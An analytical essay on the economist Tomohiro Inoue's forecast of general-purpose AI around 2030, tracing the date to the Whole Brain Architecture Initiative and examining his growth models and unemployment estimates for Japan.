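# Tomohiro Inoue on whole brain architecture and general-purpose AI by 2030

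## Inoue and the whole brain architecture programme

Tomohiro Inoue is a Japanese macroeconomist at Komazawa University in Tokyo. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task as a person can, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI) could appear around 2030 and then cause mass unemployment. The economic argument is his own, but he relied for the engineering on whole brain architecture, a Japanese research programme whose members propose to build a machine-learning module for each major part of the brain and connect the modules the way those parts are connected in the brain.

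Inoue studied computer science at Keio University, graduating in 1997, and worked at an IT company before earning a doctorate in economics from Waseda University in 2011, according to a biography from MLIT, Japan's land and transport ministry. His books include a Java textbook. In February 2015 he and Koichi Takahashi, who builds computer models of living cells at the research institute RIKEN, founded the AI社会論研究会, a study group on AI and society open to researchers, business people, officials and artists. Takahashi was also vice-chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), the non-profit that promotes the programme, so Inoue had direct access to the people doing the work. He read that work closely but did not contribute to it. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021), the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs WBAI, thanked 39 people by name for their help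 with the research, including Takahashi but not Inoue. Yamakawa (2017) did, however, adapt Inoue's charts of economic growth in *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*, a set of lecture slides.

### Specialised and general-purpose AI

In his 2018 lecture slides, *人工知能は未来の経済をどう変えるか？*, Inoue defined general-purpose AI as AI that can apply its intelligence in varied situations, as humans do. He classed every AI system then in existence as specialised AI, which serves one purpose. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, a report of a public event in August 2016 where Inoue and Takahashi both spoke, gives search engines and Apple's voice assistant Siri as examples of specialised AI.

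*汎用人工知能の研究動向*, by the brain researchers Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), defines an AI as general-purpose if its designers built it to acquire many skills rather than to solve a problem they had in mind. A long list of abilities is not enough. In 2017 Yamakawa illustrated this with "big switch" AI, a collection of separately trained systems with a switch that selects the right one for each task. With enough systems, such a machine could handle many tasks and might satisfy Inoue's wording, but it would not satisfy Yamakawa's, because it would need fresh practice for every new task and nothing it learned in one would help it in another. Yamakawa traced the remaining difficulty to a shortage of data. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could already match people at a task with plentiful examples. An unfamiliar situation offers few examples, so a general system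 has to recombine things it learned elsewhere.

### How the programme began

Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, spent the summer of 2013 discussing brain-like AI with Yuuji Ichisugi of AIST, a national research institute, and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. In a 2015 interview for Dentsu-ho, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, he recalled that progress in deep learning and neuroscience had made them ask whether brain-like AI was now feasible. They held their first open seminar that December. In *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*, Ichisugi gives the attendance as about 100, and about 250 for the next seminar a month later. Takahashi organised a session in western Japan in June 2014. The chairman of the internet company Dwango attended an early seminar, and in October 2014 the company opened an AI laboratory with Yamakawa as its director.

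WBAI followed in August 2015. In *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, Arakawa and Yamakawa described its purpose as supporting research that studies the brain's entire architecture to work toward AI with human-like cognitive abilities. It ran seminars and hackathons, wrote teaching materials and developed shared software. The founders chose to make it a non-profit. In an interview transcript published by the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*, 2017), Yamakawa said he wanted the first general-purpose AI to be a public good and worried that private control of the architecture would prevent that. He also said WBAI's official target for AGI was around 2030.

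### The central hypothesis

In his 2017 slides, Yamakawa states the hypothesis on which everything else in the programme rests. He proposes that the brain achieves its functions by combining machine-learning devices, each with a well-defined job, in a definite way, and that by imitating this, engineers can combine artificial learning devices into a general-purpose intelligent machine with human ability or better. The engineering claim does not follow automatically from the biological one, since engineers could accept that the brain is such an assembly and still fail to identify the right devices or connections.

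Ichisugi (2014), in *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性*, treated three parts of the brain as different kinds of learning machine. The neocortex, a sheet of tissue about two millimetres thick and divided into some 50 areas, finds regularities in unlabelled incoming signals. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward. The hippocampus works as an associative memory. Ichisugi compared the basal ganglia to a computer's processor and the hippocampus to its memory, and suggested that the brain may manage so many different tasks because it has both.

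If a robot with these three modules had to fetch a cup, the neocortex module would take in camera images and pass on a much shorter description, such as "a cup, on a table, to the left". The hippocampus module would compare the scene with stored experience to estimate where in the building the robot is. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) gave the hippocampus this job of building a map and finding one's place on it at the same time. The basal ganglia module would use the description and location to assign a value to each possible action and select one.

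A teaching signal then comes back. In textbook reinforcement learning, the name for this trial-and-error method, the signal is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the module had assigned to the old situation, V(s′) is the value of the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted, and the module raises its estimate. Yamakawa used this case in 2021 to show how anatomy and software could correspond. Part of the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, calculates the values of actions, and another cell group, the substantia nigra pars compacta, calculates the error. The dopamine pathway from the substantia nigra pars compacta in the anatomical diagram becomes the error signal in the software diagram.

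### Three sub-hypotheses

At the 2016 event, Takahashi split the central hypothesis into three parts. He conceded that nobody had fully proved the approach would work; the plan was to build and test.

His first sub-hypothesis is that the brain is modular. As evidence, Hitachi's report lists the grouping of neocortical neurons into columns, the finding that almost any two places in the neocortex are linked in two steps, and new images of the networks between nerve cells. Takahashi concluded only that the brain has a degree of modularity at the scale of large structures, and that clear boundaries are hard to draw at the microscopic scale. The two-step finding is odd support for even that much, because a network in which nearly everything lies two steps from everything else is also tightly integrated. Yamakawa himself later called the brain "a fairly closely linked system".

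The second claim is that each brain organ can be defined as a learning machine. Takahashi thought this was far from self-evident. To establish it, researchers would have to write out what each organ does or find a single consistent computational principle that accounts for its behaviour. Ichisugi, one of the programme's founders, wrote in 2014 that computational models of the main organs involved in intelligence were already available, if incomplete. He dismissed the idea of an undiscovered principle of brain computation as a modern form of vitalism, because the successful models to date were all quite ordinary information processing. In 2021 Yamakawa, another founder, reported that neuroscientists had described operating principles for only a few regions. Both can be right, because a rough model of what the basal ganglia are for is much less detailed than a specification that a programmer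 could follow.

Takahashi's last sub-hypothesis is that cognition emerges once the modules work together, and he mostly raised doubts about it. What a single learning machine does, such as recognising objects, looks different in kind from what a whole brain does. Developers who join several learning machines also run into problems that conventional software engineering does not cover. This sub-hypothesis seems the weakest of the three, since neither anatomy nor the success of any single module bears on it directly, and only an assembled system could settle it.

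### Why learn from the brain at all

Yamakawa's main reason for modelling AI on the brain is that doing so reduces the number of designs to consider. Developers can combine learning algorithms in so many ways that trying them all by machine would have taken more computing power than anyone could then obtain, whereas the brain is one arrangement already known to produce general intelligence. In his 2017 lecture, Yamakawa added that a nearly uniform mechanism in the neocortex learns functions as different as language, music and movement, which suggests that a general learning method exists.

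Ichisugi argued from learning theory that neuroscience can help in the design of learning algorithms. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem, so a good one needs assumptions suited to the problems it will be used on. Evolution has built such assumptions about the real world into the brain, and neuroscience can help uncover them.

Takahashi gave more commercial reasons in Hitachi's report. The brain solves many kinds of problem and acts without waiting for instructions. A machine that copied how human minds work would also be easier to introduce into society, and it would be worth more if it could handle more situations unaided. This last point is close to Inoue's concern, because his economic argument depends on AI replacing intellectual labour without supervision. Yamakawa also hoped that an AI with a human-like design would be easier to communicate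 with and more likely to share human values.

Yamakawa acknowledged an objection in his own material. Engineers have often borrowed single features from living things, and his examples include a quiet train pantograph modelled on the owl, water-repellent surfaces modelled on the lotus leaf, and image-recognition networks modelled on the visual cortex. For borrowing the organisation of an entire system, he could only write "no actual examples?", and he noted the worry that the brain might become a shackle for engineers. He replied that a brain-wide plan would help precisely where systems are large and hard to integrate.

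### The brain reference architecture

By 2021 the programme had turned the hypothesis into a working method, which the University of Tokyo announced that September in *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021). The neuroscience literature is too large for one person to master, and few people know both neuroscience and software. Yamakawa therefore divided the work between specialists, who write a standard description of the brain for software developers, called a brain reference architecture, and programmers, who build from it.

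The specialists begin with anatomy, drawing a graph in which each node is a circuit in the brain and each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres carrying signals from one circuit to another. The smallest node they allow is a population of neurons of essentially one type within one region. Yamakawa chose this middle scale because a diagram of just the large organs is too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and a model of the chemistry inside neurons is too demanding to design and run. The anatomical data come mainly from humans for the neocortex, and from monkeys and rodents for many other regions.

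Next they assign functions. They pick a region, decide what it does overall, and break that job into smaller ones in as many ways as the wiring permits. Then they discard every candidate that conflicts with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. Neuroscientists more often look for neural activity that tracks something outside the animal, such as its location, but this works only in regions where the correlation is clear. Yamakawa's method can cover almost the whole brain, because anatomists know the wiring almost everywhere. It involves guesswork, since several breakdowns can fit the same wiring, and he calls the resulting diagrams hypothetical for that reason. His rules allow contradictory diagrams in the database.

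Programmers then write software to fit, starting with simple hand-written rules in every component. They replace these with learning algorithms one at a time, because a system with several learning components quickly becomes hard to control. This is a practical response to Takahashi's third worry. Generality is supposed to come later, from merging programs. If programs for two different tasks both contain a component for the same brain circuit, developers can keep the better version or design one that serves both, which makes knowledge from one task available to the other. They need the shared anatomy to tell which components match.

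### What existed by 2021

The finished pieces were small. Yamakawa listed a prototype anatomical database, software platforms for running modules together, and a first functional diagram made with the new method, which identified the part of the entorhinal cortex (a region next to the hippocampus) that tracks one's position while moving. A second study used the method to interpret signals between areas of the neocortex. Work on eye movements and a few other functions was under way. Earlier, *コネクトームを基盤とした全脳アーキテクチャの開発*, by Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, had proposed a development platform based on measured wiring from the entire brain.

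Taniguchi and colleagues also described working robots that learned concepts of objects and the words for them from people, learned to use objects through their own experience, and learned the names of places. These robots combined modules according to an older and simpler proposal by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, that the neocortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum each specialise in a different type of learning. Their builders had not used the brain reference architecture, and work to match the two was still in progress.

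All four milestones on Yamakawa's roadmap lay ahead:

- an anatomical graph of nearly the whole brain
- functional diagrams covering nearly the whole brain
- integrated software covering nearly the whole brain
- a stage at which researchers test that software, mainly in a virtual environment, and revise it as neuroscience advances

In 2021, merging the parts was still only planned, and Yamakawa allowed that something might be missing even after they all appeared to work together. In 2017 he had told the Future of Life Institute that one might say, for argument's sake, that a third of the process was complete, but he was counting brain functions for which some comparable algorithm existed. The 2021 milestones measure progress towards an assembled brain, and by that measure the programme had barely started. His survey of rival projects mentioned large language models only in passing, though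 they would later change both his views and Inoue's.

Work has continued on a modest scale. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language (2022)* applied the method to how the brain might divide speech into sounds and words. In *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計*, a design for a brain-like AGI, Ichisugi, Naoto Takahashi of AIST and colleagues had confirmed that the individual techniques worked and judged that full integration was possible, but had not achieved it. WBAI remains active, and in April Yamakawa (2026), in *[Deadline Extended] WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, was inviting nominations for its annual research prize.

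### How whole brain emulation differs

Inoue sharply distinguishes whole brain architecture from whole brain emulation, a second route to general-purpose AI. To emulate a brain, researchers would record its entire network and reproduce it in software. According to Hitachi's report, that network has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. For whole brain architecture, by contrast, Yamakawa described to the Future of Life Institute diagrams connecting hundreds of machine-learning modules, with the brain as a "coarse reference".

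The two routes also require different knowledge. Someone building a whole brain architecture has to understand what each part does but may ignore most of the detail. Someone emulating a brain could in principle copy the detail without understanding it, provided the copy was good enough. Yamakawa thought neuroscience was far from making such a copy possible, because nobody could observe the activity of a whole brain finely enough in space and time. He added that even with such recordings, it would still be difficult to connect the biological processes to working principles.

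Inoue reasoned that because a whole brain architecture imitates the brain without fully copying it, an AI built that way would lack some human senses and sensibilities. He therefore expected certain kinds of work to stay with people. The founders' writings only partly support this view. Ichisugi agreed that engineers need not reproduce human emotions and desires, and should design new ones to suit the machine's purpose. But he expected an artificial brain to be as creative as a human one.

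## How Inoue arrived at general-purpose AI around 2030

The difference between whole brain architecture and whole brain emulation gave Inoue his date. He thought engineers could connect imitation modules long before anyone could copy a whole brain, and he took the timing from the researchers who were trying. The steps of his reasoning lie scattered across his 2016 book *人工知能と経済の未来* (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy*), a conference paper from the same year and the slides of his 2018 invited talk. In order, they run roughly like this:

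1. Engineers can reach general-purpose AI by imitating the human brain.
2. They can do so in two ways: whole brain emulation or whole brain architecture.
3. Copying every connection is far off.
4. Imitating the modules is much easier.
5. The people working on the modules expect results around 2030.
6. An economist should therefore plan for general-purpose AI around that year.

The year 2030 comes entirely from what the researchers expected. Everything else in the argument could be sound and still give no date.

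### The timeline

Inoue's 2018 slides include a timeline with three eras. Specialised AI lasts until 2030, the era of whole brain architecture follows, and whole brain emulation begins in 2120. He did not show how he arrived at either year. He also wrote in the slides that research on general-purpose AI had only just begun, and he put a question mark after 2030 in a table of industrial revolutions. The 2016 book has the same turning point. The futures scholar Chen reviewed its Chinese translation for a Taiwanese university newspaper in *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, and described 2030 as the watershed between an age of specialised AI and an age of general-purpose AI.

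Others expected emulation much sooner than 2120. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise cited a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University, who put it around the middle of this century. Inoue's view of what people could still do better than machines depends on which estimate is right, but the 2030 date does not.

### How the wording changed

In *第二の大分岐* (*The Second Great Divergence*), a 2016 paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Inoue wrote that WBAI expected research and development to be in sight of its goal by 2030, but he gave no reference for this. His phrase, 目処が立つ, means that people can see how and roughly when they will finish a job, even if it may still take years. Later in the paper, he discussed what would follow if general-purpose AI appeared around 2030. He was now applying the date to a working machine, though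 only as a hypothetical.

The reporter who covered his August 2016 talk for Hitachi went further, writing that people expected general-purpose AI to be complete around 2030. In a heading on the same page, it is "born" that year. Neither is a quotation, and Inoue may have spoken more carefully. But *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, his 2026 slides for Japan's communications ministry, summarizes the book's forecast as general-purpose AI appearing around 2030, with no condition attached.

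Yamakawa explained the 2030 date in an interview on 5 April 2017. In the Future of Life Institute's full transcript, he called 2030 WBAI's official goal and, a few sentences later, the average of the estimates of people involved in WBAI. He added that WBAI, as an organisation that promotes AGI, was not going to name a date 100 years off. The institute's shortened version, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), kept the average but cut the goal and the remark about promotion, so its readers would take 2030 for a plain forecast. The interview came after Inoue's paper and is not proof that WBAI reached its 2016 outlook in the same way, but this is likely because both give the same year.

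Each change of wording drops a distinction. A goal is what an organisation hopes to do, and it can be worth setting even when success is unlikely, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Researchers who have their goal in sight still have to build and test the machine. Someone then has to make it cheap and reliable enough for employers to buy before it can put anyone out of work. Even if WBAI's members met the expectation in Inoue's paper exactly, general-purpose AI might still reach workplaces years after 2030.

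Yamakawa used the same Japanese expression in his January 2017 lecture, but in the negative. On one slide, he drew a timeline in which nearly all the basic parts of AGI were available by 2016 and developers would combine them on the way to a complete human-like AI in "202X", an unspecified year in the 2020s. On another, he placed some human abilities beyond a wall, with still no prospect of achieving them (まだまだ目処がたたない).

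### Why the average is weak evidence

Researchers who thought WBAI's approach was hopeless would mostly not have joined, and anyone who answered "never" could not have been included in the average year.

The members' answers were probably not independent either, because they went to the same seminars and read the same forecasts. Yamakawa said he was inclined to agree with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's well-known prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. If his colleagues had that date in mind too, averaging their answers would have reproduced Kurzweil's forecast without testing it.

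An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. Answers of 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032 average 2030, and so do answers of 2022, 2024, 2026, 2028 and 2050. Yamakawa did not say how many people had answered or how far apart their answers were. He also gave no probabilities, though the interviewer had asked for the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, by 2040 and by 2100.

Yamakawa's own earlier estimate is another reason for caution. Answering a survey by Bostrom and colleagues around 2011–12, he had said 2023, eleven or twelve years away. In 2017 the WBAI average was thirteen years away, although he personally thought AGI might come sooner. Yamakawa knew of this pattern, because a 2014 paper he wrote with Arakawa and Ichise cited work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that experts had for decades predicted that AGI was a few decades away. The paper said that anyone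 who wanted to offer more than a hope should list the cognitive functions required and the methods available for each, and then analyse the gaps. Yamakawa offered no such analysis in the 2017 interview. He supposed that the work was one-third complete only for the sake of argument, and he gave no rate of progress from which to calculate a year.

### The engineering premises

Brains have general intelligence, which is the best evidence that engineers can reach it by imitating them. This makes such a machine possible in principle, but doesn't show when it will be built. In 2014 Ichisugi made about as strong a case as a specialist could, but named no year. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise were more cautious. They thought the brain was a strong source of hints, but wrote that scientists did not yet understand it well enough to build a brain-like computer just by imitating it.

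Inoue presented his two methods as ways to reproduce a whole brain, and they are a fair list of those, but there are other ways to reach general-purpose AI. A few slides earlier he had included a map of the field, drawn by Yamakawa, on which some projects learn from the brain and others rely on engineering. The omission matters little for his date, because another route could only bring general-purpose AI forward, as Inoue later thought large language models had done. It matters more for his claims about what the machine would lack, because those depend on how engineers build it.

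Inoue had good reason to expect working modules before a full copy of the brain. Yamakawa argued in his 2017 lecture that whole brain architecture had only just become feasible, because deep learning now supplied a model of the neocortex, long the main obstacle, and neuroscientists were mapping the brain's wiring. But Inoue placed emulation about a century away, so whole brain architecture could be far easier than emulation and still take fifty years.

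### What the economic model assumes

These doubts do not affect the equations in Inoue's 2016 paper, because there he simply assumed the machine. He wrote that he would suppose general-purpose AI appears and can readily replace human labour, and then ask what happens to the economy. He started from the standard production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machinery, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI and robots do all the work, labour drops out and the gains stop shrinking:

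Y = AK

In a simple version, people invest a fixed share s of output and machines never wear out. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K, which equals sA, and output grows at g + sA, where g is the growth rate of technology. Since A keeps rising, growth speeds up every year. The derivation uses neither neuroscience nor the year 2030. Inoue listed two references, a history of how Europe pulled ahead of China and Robert Solow's 1956 paper on economic growth.

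He set the same condition in a 2015 version for the AI society's study group on AGI and in a 2017 journal article. Both abstracts contain the sentence "If AGI substitutes perfectly for human labor, the AK-type economy will occur." Perfect substitution is a stronger condition than the high substitutability he assumed in the Japanese text of the 2016 paper. The difference matters because labour can remain a bottleneck if some tasks still need people.

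The result holds whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2080, so it is not evidence for either year. In his 2018 slides, however, Inoue marked 2030 on the horizontal axis of a growth chart as the point where fast-growing economies split from the rest. A reader could easily assume from the chart that the model had produced the date.

### The case for relying on the specialists

Inoue was still right to ask the engineers, because economists have no special insight into how hard it is to build a hippocampus in software. In *経済学者は人工知能の夢を見るか*, a February 2016 talk to a communications ministry panel, the Waseda University economist Masazumi Wakatabe left the question of how far AI would develop to scientists and engineers. He thought social scientists should work out the conditions for an age of intelligent machines and the policies it would need. Inoue could follow the technical work better than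 most economists, since he had a computing degree and a WBAI vice-chair had co-founded his study group, but a date he came up with himself would have had less support than one from the engineers.

Specialists have also been too cautious at times. At a June 2025 seminar of Japan's Ministry of Finance, a speaker said that AI researchers' predicted dates had almost always proved too late, with human-like physical work by robots among the few exceptions. Earlier predictions had repeatedly been pushed back, so something probably changed with deep learning. By 2025 Inoue had tentatively brought his own date for general-purpose AI forward to 2027. WBAI's members may therefore prove roughly right about the year, even if general-purpose AI comes from an approach they were not pursuing.

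Other Japanese researchers doubted the brain-based route at the time. In *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI*, a paper for the government research institute RIETI, Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017) contrasted AI trained on big data, which was already in practical use, with AI that imitates the brain. They reported high hopes for brain-imitating AI in the medium to long term but wrote that it still faced major obstacles to practical use. Brain-imitating AI is a broader category than whole brain architecture, so the paper is only indirect evidence against WBAI's date.

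According to MLIT's summary of a talk Inoue gave in September 2018, he said many AI researchers doubted that anyone could develop general-purpose AI. He also gave a different reason for expecting it, predicting that AI would understand the meaning of words by about 2025, after which general-purpose AI might appear. He argued that Japan should prepare anyway, because people should always consider the worst case and try to reduce the risk.

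This is his best defence of the final step, since a government can sensibly prepare for something it thinks unlikely if the damage would be great enough. But a government preparing for the worst case needs the earliest plausible date rather than an average, so Yamakawa's old estimate of 2023 would have served better than 2030.

### The barrier of life

The Hitachi report quotes Inoue as saying that general-purpose AI built as a whole brain architecture would be only a man-made imitation, so it would differ from a human brain and could not get over the "barrier of life" (生命の壁). It would therefore be unlikely to show exactly the same hospitality as a person. In Chen's account of the book, the barrier consists of human desires and feelings.

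In his 2018 slides, Inoue presented a flash of insight as the product of combining ideas and judging the combinations by sensibility. A machine can make combinations, but if it lacks some human senses, it is poorly equipped to judge them. Applying this to business in his talk at MLIT, he said that the more novel a product is, the less able AI is to tell whether it will sell, whereas people can guess to some extent from their own senses and desires.

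An incomplete copy of the brain need not lack feelings, because engineers choose what to leave out. In his 2017 lecture, Yamakawa listed the amygdala, which is heavily involved in emotion, among the brain structures to model. Ichisugi suggested giving an artificial brain pleasure in doing its tasks well and discomfort at physical shocks, so that a robot would avoid falling over. These feelings would differ from a person's because engineers had designed them for another purpose, which is a weaker limit than one that no imitation could overcome. Yamakawa had also told Dentsu-ho in 2015 that creative work mostly consisted of combining elements and evaluating the results, and he expected progress in deep learning to extend to it.

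Inoue doubted that the barrier would protect every worker behind it. He gave the example of bartenders, whose work includes entertaining customers. A customer who wants a pleasant evening may not care whether the bartender feels anything. Inoue said that an AI that keeps learning by imitating people could well surpass them in hospitality, and that only some bartenders would continue to outperform the machines.

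A full copy of a brain would remove the barrier altogether. Until then, some human sensibility would remain unique to people, for about 90 years after 2030 on Inoue's timeline or about 20 on Sandberg and Bostrom's.

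## How the 2030 date sets his timetable for unemployment

Inoue took the 2030 date from the engineers and uses it in his own argument about technological unemployment, or job loss caused by new technology. The usual remedy is labour mobility, the movement of displaced workers into other jobs, but he doubts that it will still work after 2030.

### Why displaced workers could move

Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the assumption that the world has a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. In his 2018 slides, Inoue agreed that this was a fallacy and that technical progress had never raised unemployment in the long run. He still held that technological unemployment was real. Power looms wiped out handloom weaving, and cars wiped out coach driving. Unemployment was temporary because the people who lost such jobs found others, though some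 may have ended up poorer.

His 2026 slides trace the largest of these moves. Machinery made farming more productive, demand for food reached its limit, and workers moved to factories. The same thing later happened in manufacturing, and workers moved to services. Now IT and AI are raising productivity in services, and Inoue's diagram shows only a question mark for where workers go next.

Inoue (2025) gives his fullest explanation of why workers displaced by machines could move to other jobs in *なぜAI時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*. One person could learn to play shogi (Japanese chess), tell a cat from a dog, do office work and talk to customers, whereas a specialised AI can do only one or two such things. A machine that took over one job therefore left others open, and people had the general intelligence to learn them. Engineers kept improving the steam engine, but it never came to resemble a person.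 General-purpose AI would have the same range of abilities as the workers it displaces.

### One clerk, two kinds of AI

In the era of specialised AI, a bank might install software that can only check loan applications. The clerk who used to check them loses her job, but a nearby care home is short of staff and the software cannot look after residents. She retrains and finds work there, probably for less money. In his 2018 talk at MLIT, Inoue said that displaced clerks were moving into lower-paid manual jobs instead of up into intellectual ones. If a recession has made jobs scarce, the government can spend more, which brings employers more customers and a reason to hire the clerk.

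In Inoue's 2026 slides, general-purpose AI reaches the jobs a displaced worker would move to before she does. If she applies for work in customer support, then bookkeeping, then event planning, the software that replaced her can already do all three. She can still work in a care home until someone builds the AI into a general-purpose robot, a machine that can do most physical work a person can. Inoue said at Hitachi's 2016 event that nearly every occupation might then become unnecessary. Public spending may still bring the care home more residents, but the manager can lease another robot instead of hiring, so output rises while employment may not.

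The clerk is as adaptable as before, so better training would not solve her problem. But if AI takes over occupations one by one, several years apart, she can keep changing jobs for most of her career. Changing jobs fails in the way Inoue describes only if AI reaches the new jobs at about the same time as the old ones.

### From 2030 to 2045

Inoue expected the labour market to be what he called patchy until about 2030, with too many applicants for office work and too few for physical work. In 2025 he said Japan had about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerks and about five for construction workers. He had said in 2018 that the shortages in physical work would last until nearly 2030, partly because fully driverless trucks would take that long. He also thought AI's effect on national productivity would show up in the statistics around 2030, or 2025 at the earliest.

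In Inoue's timetable, general-purpose AI spreads gradually after it appears. Inoue (2021), in *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, uses logistics as an example. The technologies needed to automate it almost completely would all be available around 2030, and if they took about 15 years to become widespread, logistics would be almost completely automated around 2045. The 15 years is his assumption. In the same essay, he wrote that he had expected AI-driven unemployment to be common by around 2030. General-purpose AI would only just have become available by then, so specialised AI would have to cause much of that unemployment.

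According to Fuji's RIETI discussion paper *汎用AI時代を福音に変える「美意識革命」のすすめ* (2017), the 2016 book also has general-purpose AI in wide use by 2045. Fuji compares this with a forecast by the business writer Takahiro Suzuki, who estimated from the history of digital cameras that a new technology takes about 30 years to destroy the leading firms of an old industry. Sony showed a prototype digital camera in 1981, Casio had the first hit in 1995, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Suzuki also reached 2045, by counting 30 years from deep learning's breakthrough, which he dated to 2015. If general-purpose AI first appears in 2030, the same delay would last until 2060.

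### Where the tenth comes from

The title of Inoue's October 2015 article in the business weekly 週刊エコノミスト forecast that in 30 years only a tenth of the population would be able to work. The same figure appears in the title of a later interview listed in his MLIT biography.

According to Fuji's account of the book, Inoue began his calculation with the jobs he thought would be hardest for AI to do, which he calls CMH jobs, for creativity, management and hospitality. Creativity covers work such as writing novels, research and product planning. Management means running companies, shops and factories, and hospitality includes nursing, care and hotel work. About 20 million people in Japan then worked in these fields. Inoue expected AI to replace some of them too, and estimated that about half, or 10 million, would remain in 2045, which he described as just under a tenth of the population.

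This can be checked against the population figures in Higuchi's slides for a Cabinet Office forum, *将来人口推計が映し出す日本の課題* (2023). The slides include the 2012 projection, which was the one available when Inoue was writing, for 2040 and 2050, and the figure used here for 2045 is the midpoint. For comparison, Japan had 69 million people in work in October 2026, the most since comparable records began in 1953, according to 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ* (2026).

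| Compared with | Millions of people | 10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, 2020 | 126.1 | 7.9% |
| Whole population, 2045 | 102.2 | 9.8% |
| People aged 20–64, 2045 | 50.2 | 20% |
| People in work, October 2026 | 69.0 | 14% |

The forecast that "just under a tenth" of people will have work is based on the projected population for 2045, including children and pensioners. Only a little over half of Japan's population works today, so Chen's review of the Chinese edition overstates the forecast in saying that 90% of people would lose their work. Among people of working age, one in five would have a job. That would still be a collapse in employment, though some of the fall from 69 million workers would come from ageing rather than AI.

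The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI will take half of the CMH jobs. The share of the 2045 population in work would be 15% if AI took a quarter of them and 5% if it took three quarters. Inoue also assumes that every job outside CMH will disappear and that no displaced worker will move into CMH work. Yet he said in his 2018 talk that getting as many people as possible into CMH work would considerably reduce technological unemployment. An ageing country will presumably also need more carers.

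He replies that such work may not provide a living. He wrote in 2021 that the largest group in creative occupations earns 100,000 yen a year or less, and that anyone who told a struggling jobseeker to "just become a YouTuber" would probably get an angry answer. This is a reasonable point about creative work, but it does not apply to nurses or care workers, who earn wages.

### Growth without workers

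In his 2026 version of the Y = AK model, Inoue also allows for depreciation, the share δ of machinery that wears out each year. If people invest a share s of output as before, and technology starts at A₀ and grows at the rate g, the growth rate of output after t years is:

growth = sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

With the invented values s = 0.2, A₀ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.02, growth starts at 6% − 5% + 2% = 3%. After 20 years, technology is about 1.5 times as productive and growth is about 6%. After 40 years, growth is about 10% and output is about 12 times its original level, whereas an economy growing at a steady 2% would have slightly more than doubled over the same period. The starting values matter a great deal. If A₀ were 0.1, output would shrink by 1% a year at first and would not begin to grow for about 20 years.

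Inoue removed labour from the equation by assuming perfect substitution, so the equation cannot predict that labour will disappear. Inoue (2015) wrote in *The Second Great Divergence* that, under this assumption, the employment rate and labour's share of income approach 0%, and capital's share approaches 100%.

Perfect substitution means that a machine can replace any worker at any task, so machines and workers can be added together. If 70 million people work alongside machines equivalent to another 70 million, the people do half the work. If the machines multiply a hundredfold, the people do about 1%. Even then, all 70 million could stay employed at a wage no higher than the cost of a machine doing the same work. Employment approaches zero only if that wage falls below what people will accept or can live on.

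The assumption also has to hold almost completely. Suppose 100 workers share ten equally time-consuming tasks and machines take over nine. All 100 can move to the tenth task and support ten times the output, if customers want that much. If machines take over the tenth task too, no workers are needed. In his 2018 talk, Inoue described a future economy without perfect substitution, in which people still do research, management and product planning. His one-tenth forecast and his 0% employment rate therefore apply to different cases.

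Inoue's remedy is an unconditional basic income of 70,000 yen a month for everyone, so that people who own no capital can live and firms still have customers. In 2018 he estimated that this would cost about 100 trillion yen a year and require 64 trillion in new revenue. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the former US presidential adviser Gene Sperling would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

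### From capability to job loss

Employers may have no reason to replace workers even when the technology exists. Inoue made this point at Hitachi's event about a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated that 47% of US workers were in jobs at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. He noted that they had considered only what was technically possible. If a machine costs more to install than a person costs to employ, the firm keeps the person. He said nobody could yet tell whether the jobs they listed would disappear, because that depended partly on how far real wages fell.

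That caveat also counts against his own forecast. A machine that costs the equivalent of 2 million yen a year is cheaper than a worker paid 3 million but more expensive than one paid 1.8 million. As displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, pay falls and fewer machines are worth buying. Job losses would slow, though the people still in work would be poorer. Falling pay does less to protect jobs from general-purpose AI because it is software and, as Inoue argued in 2025, costs very little to buy or run. Robots, by contrast, need installation, power and maintenance. He expected even the software to take years to reduce office employment, since firms have to reorganise their work around it.

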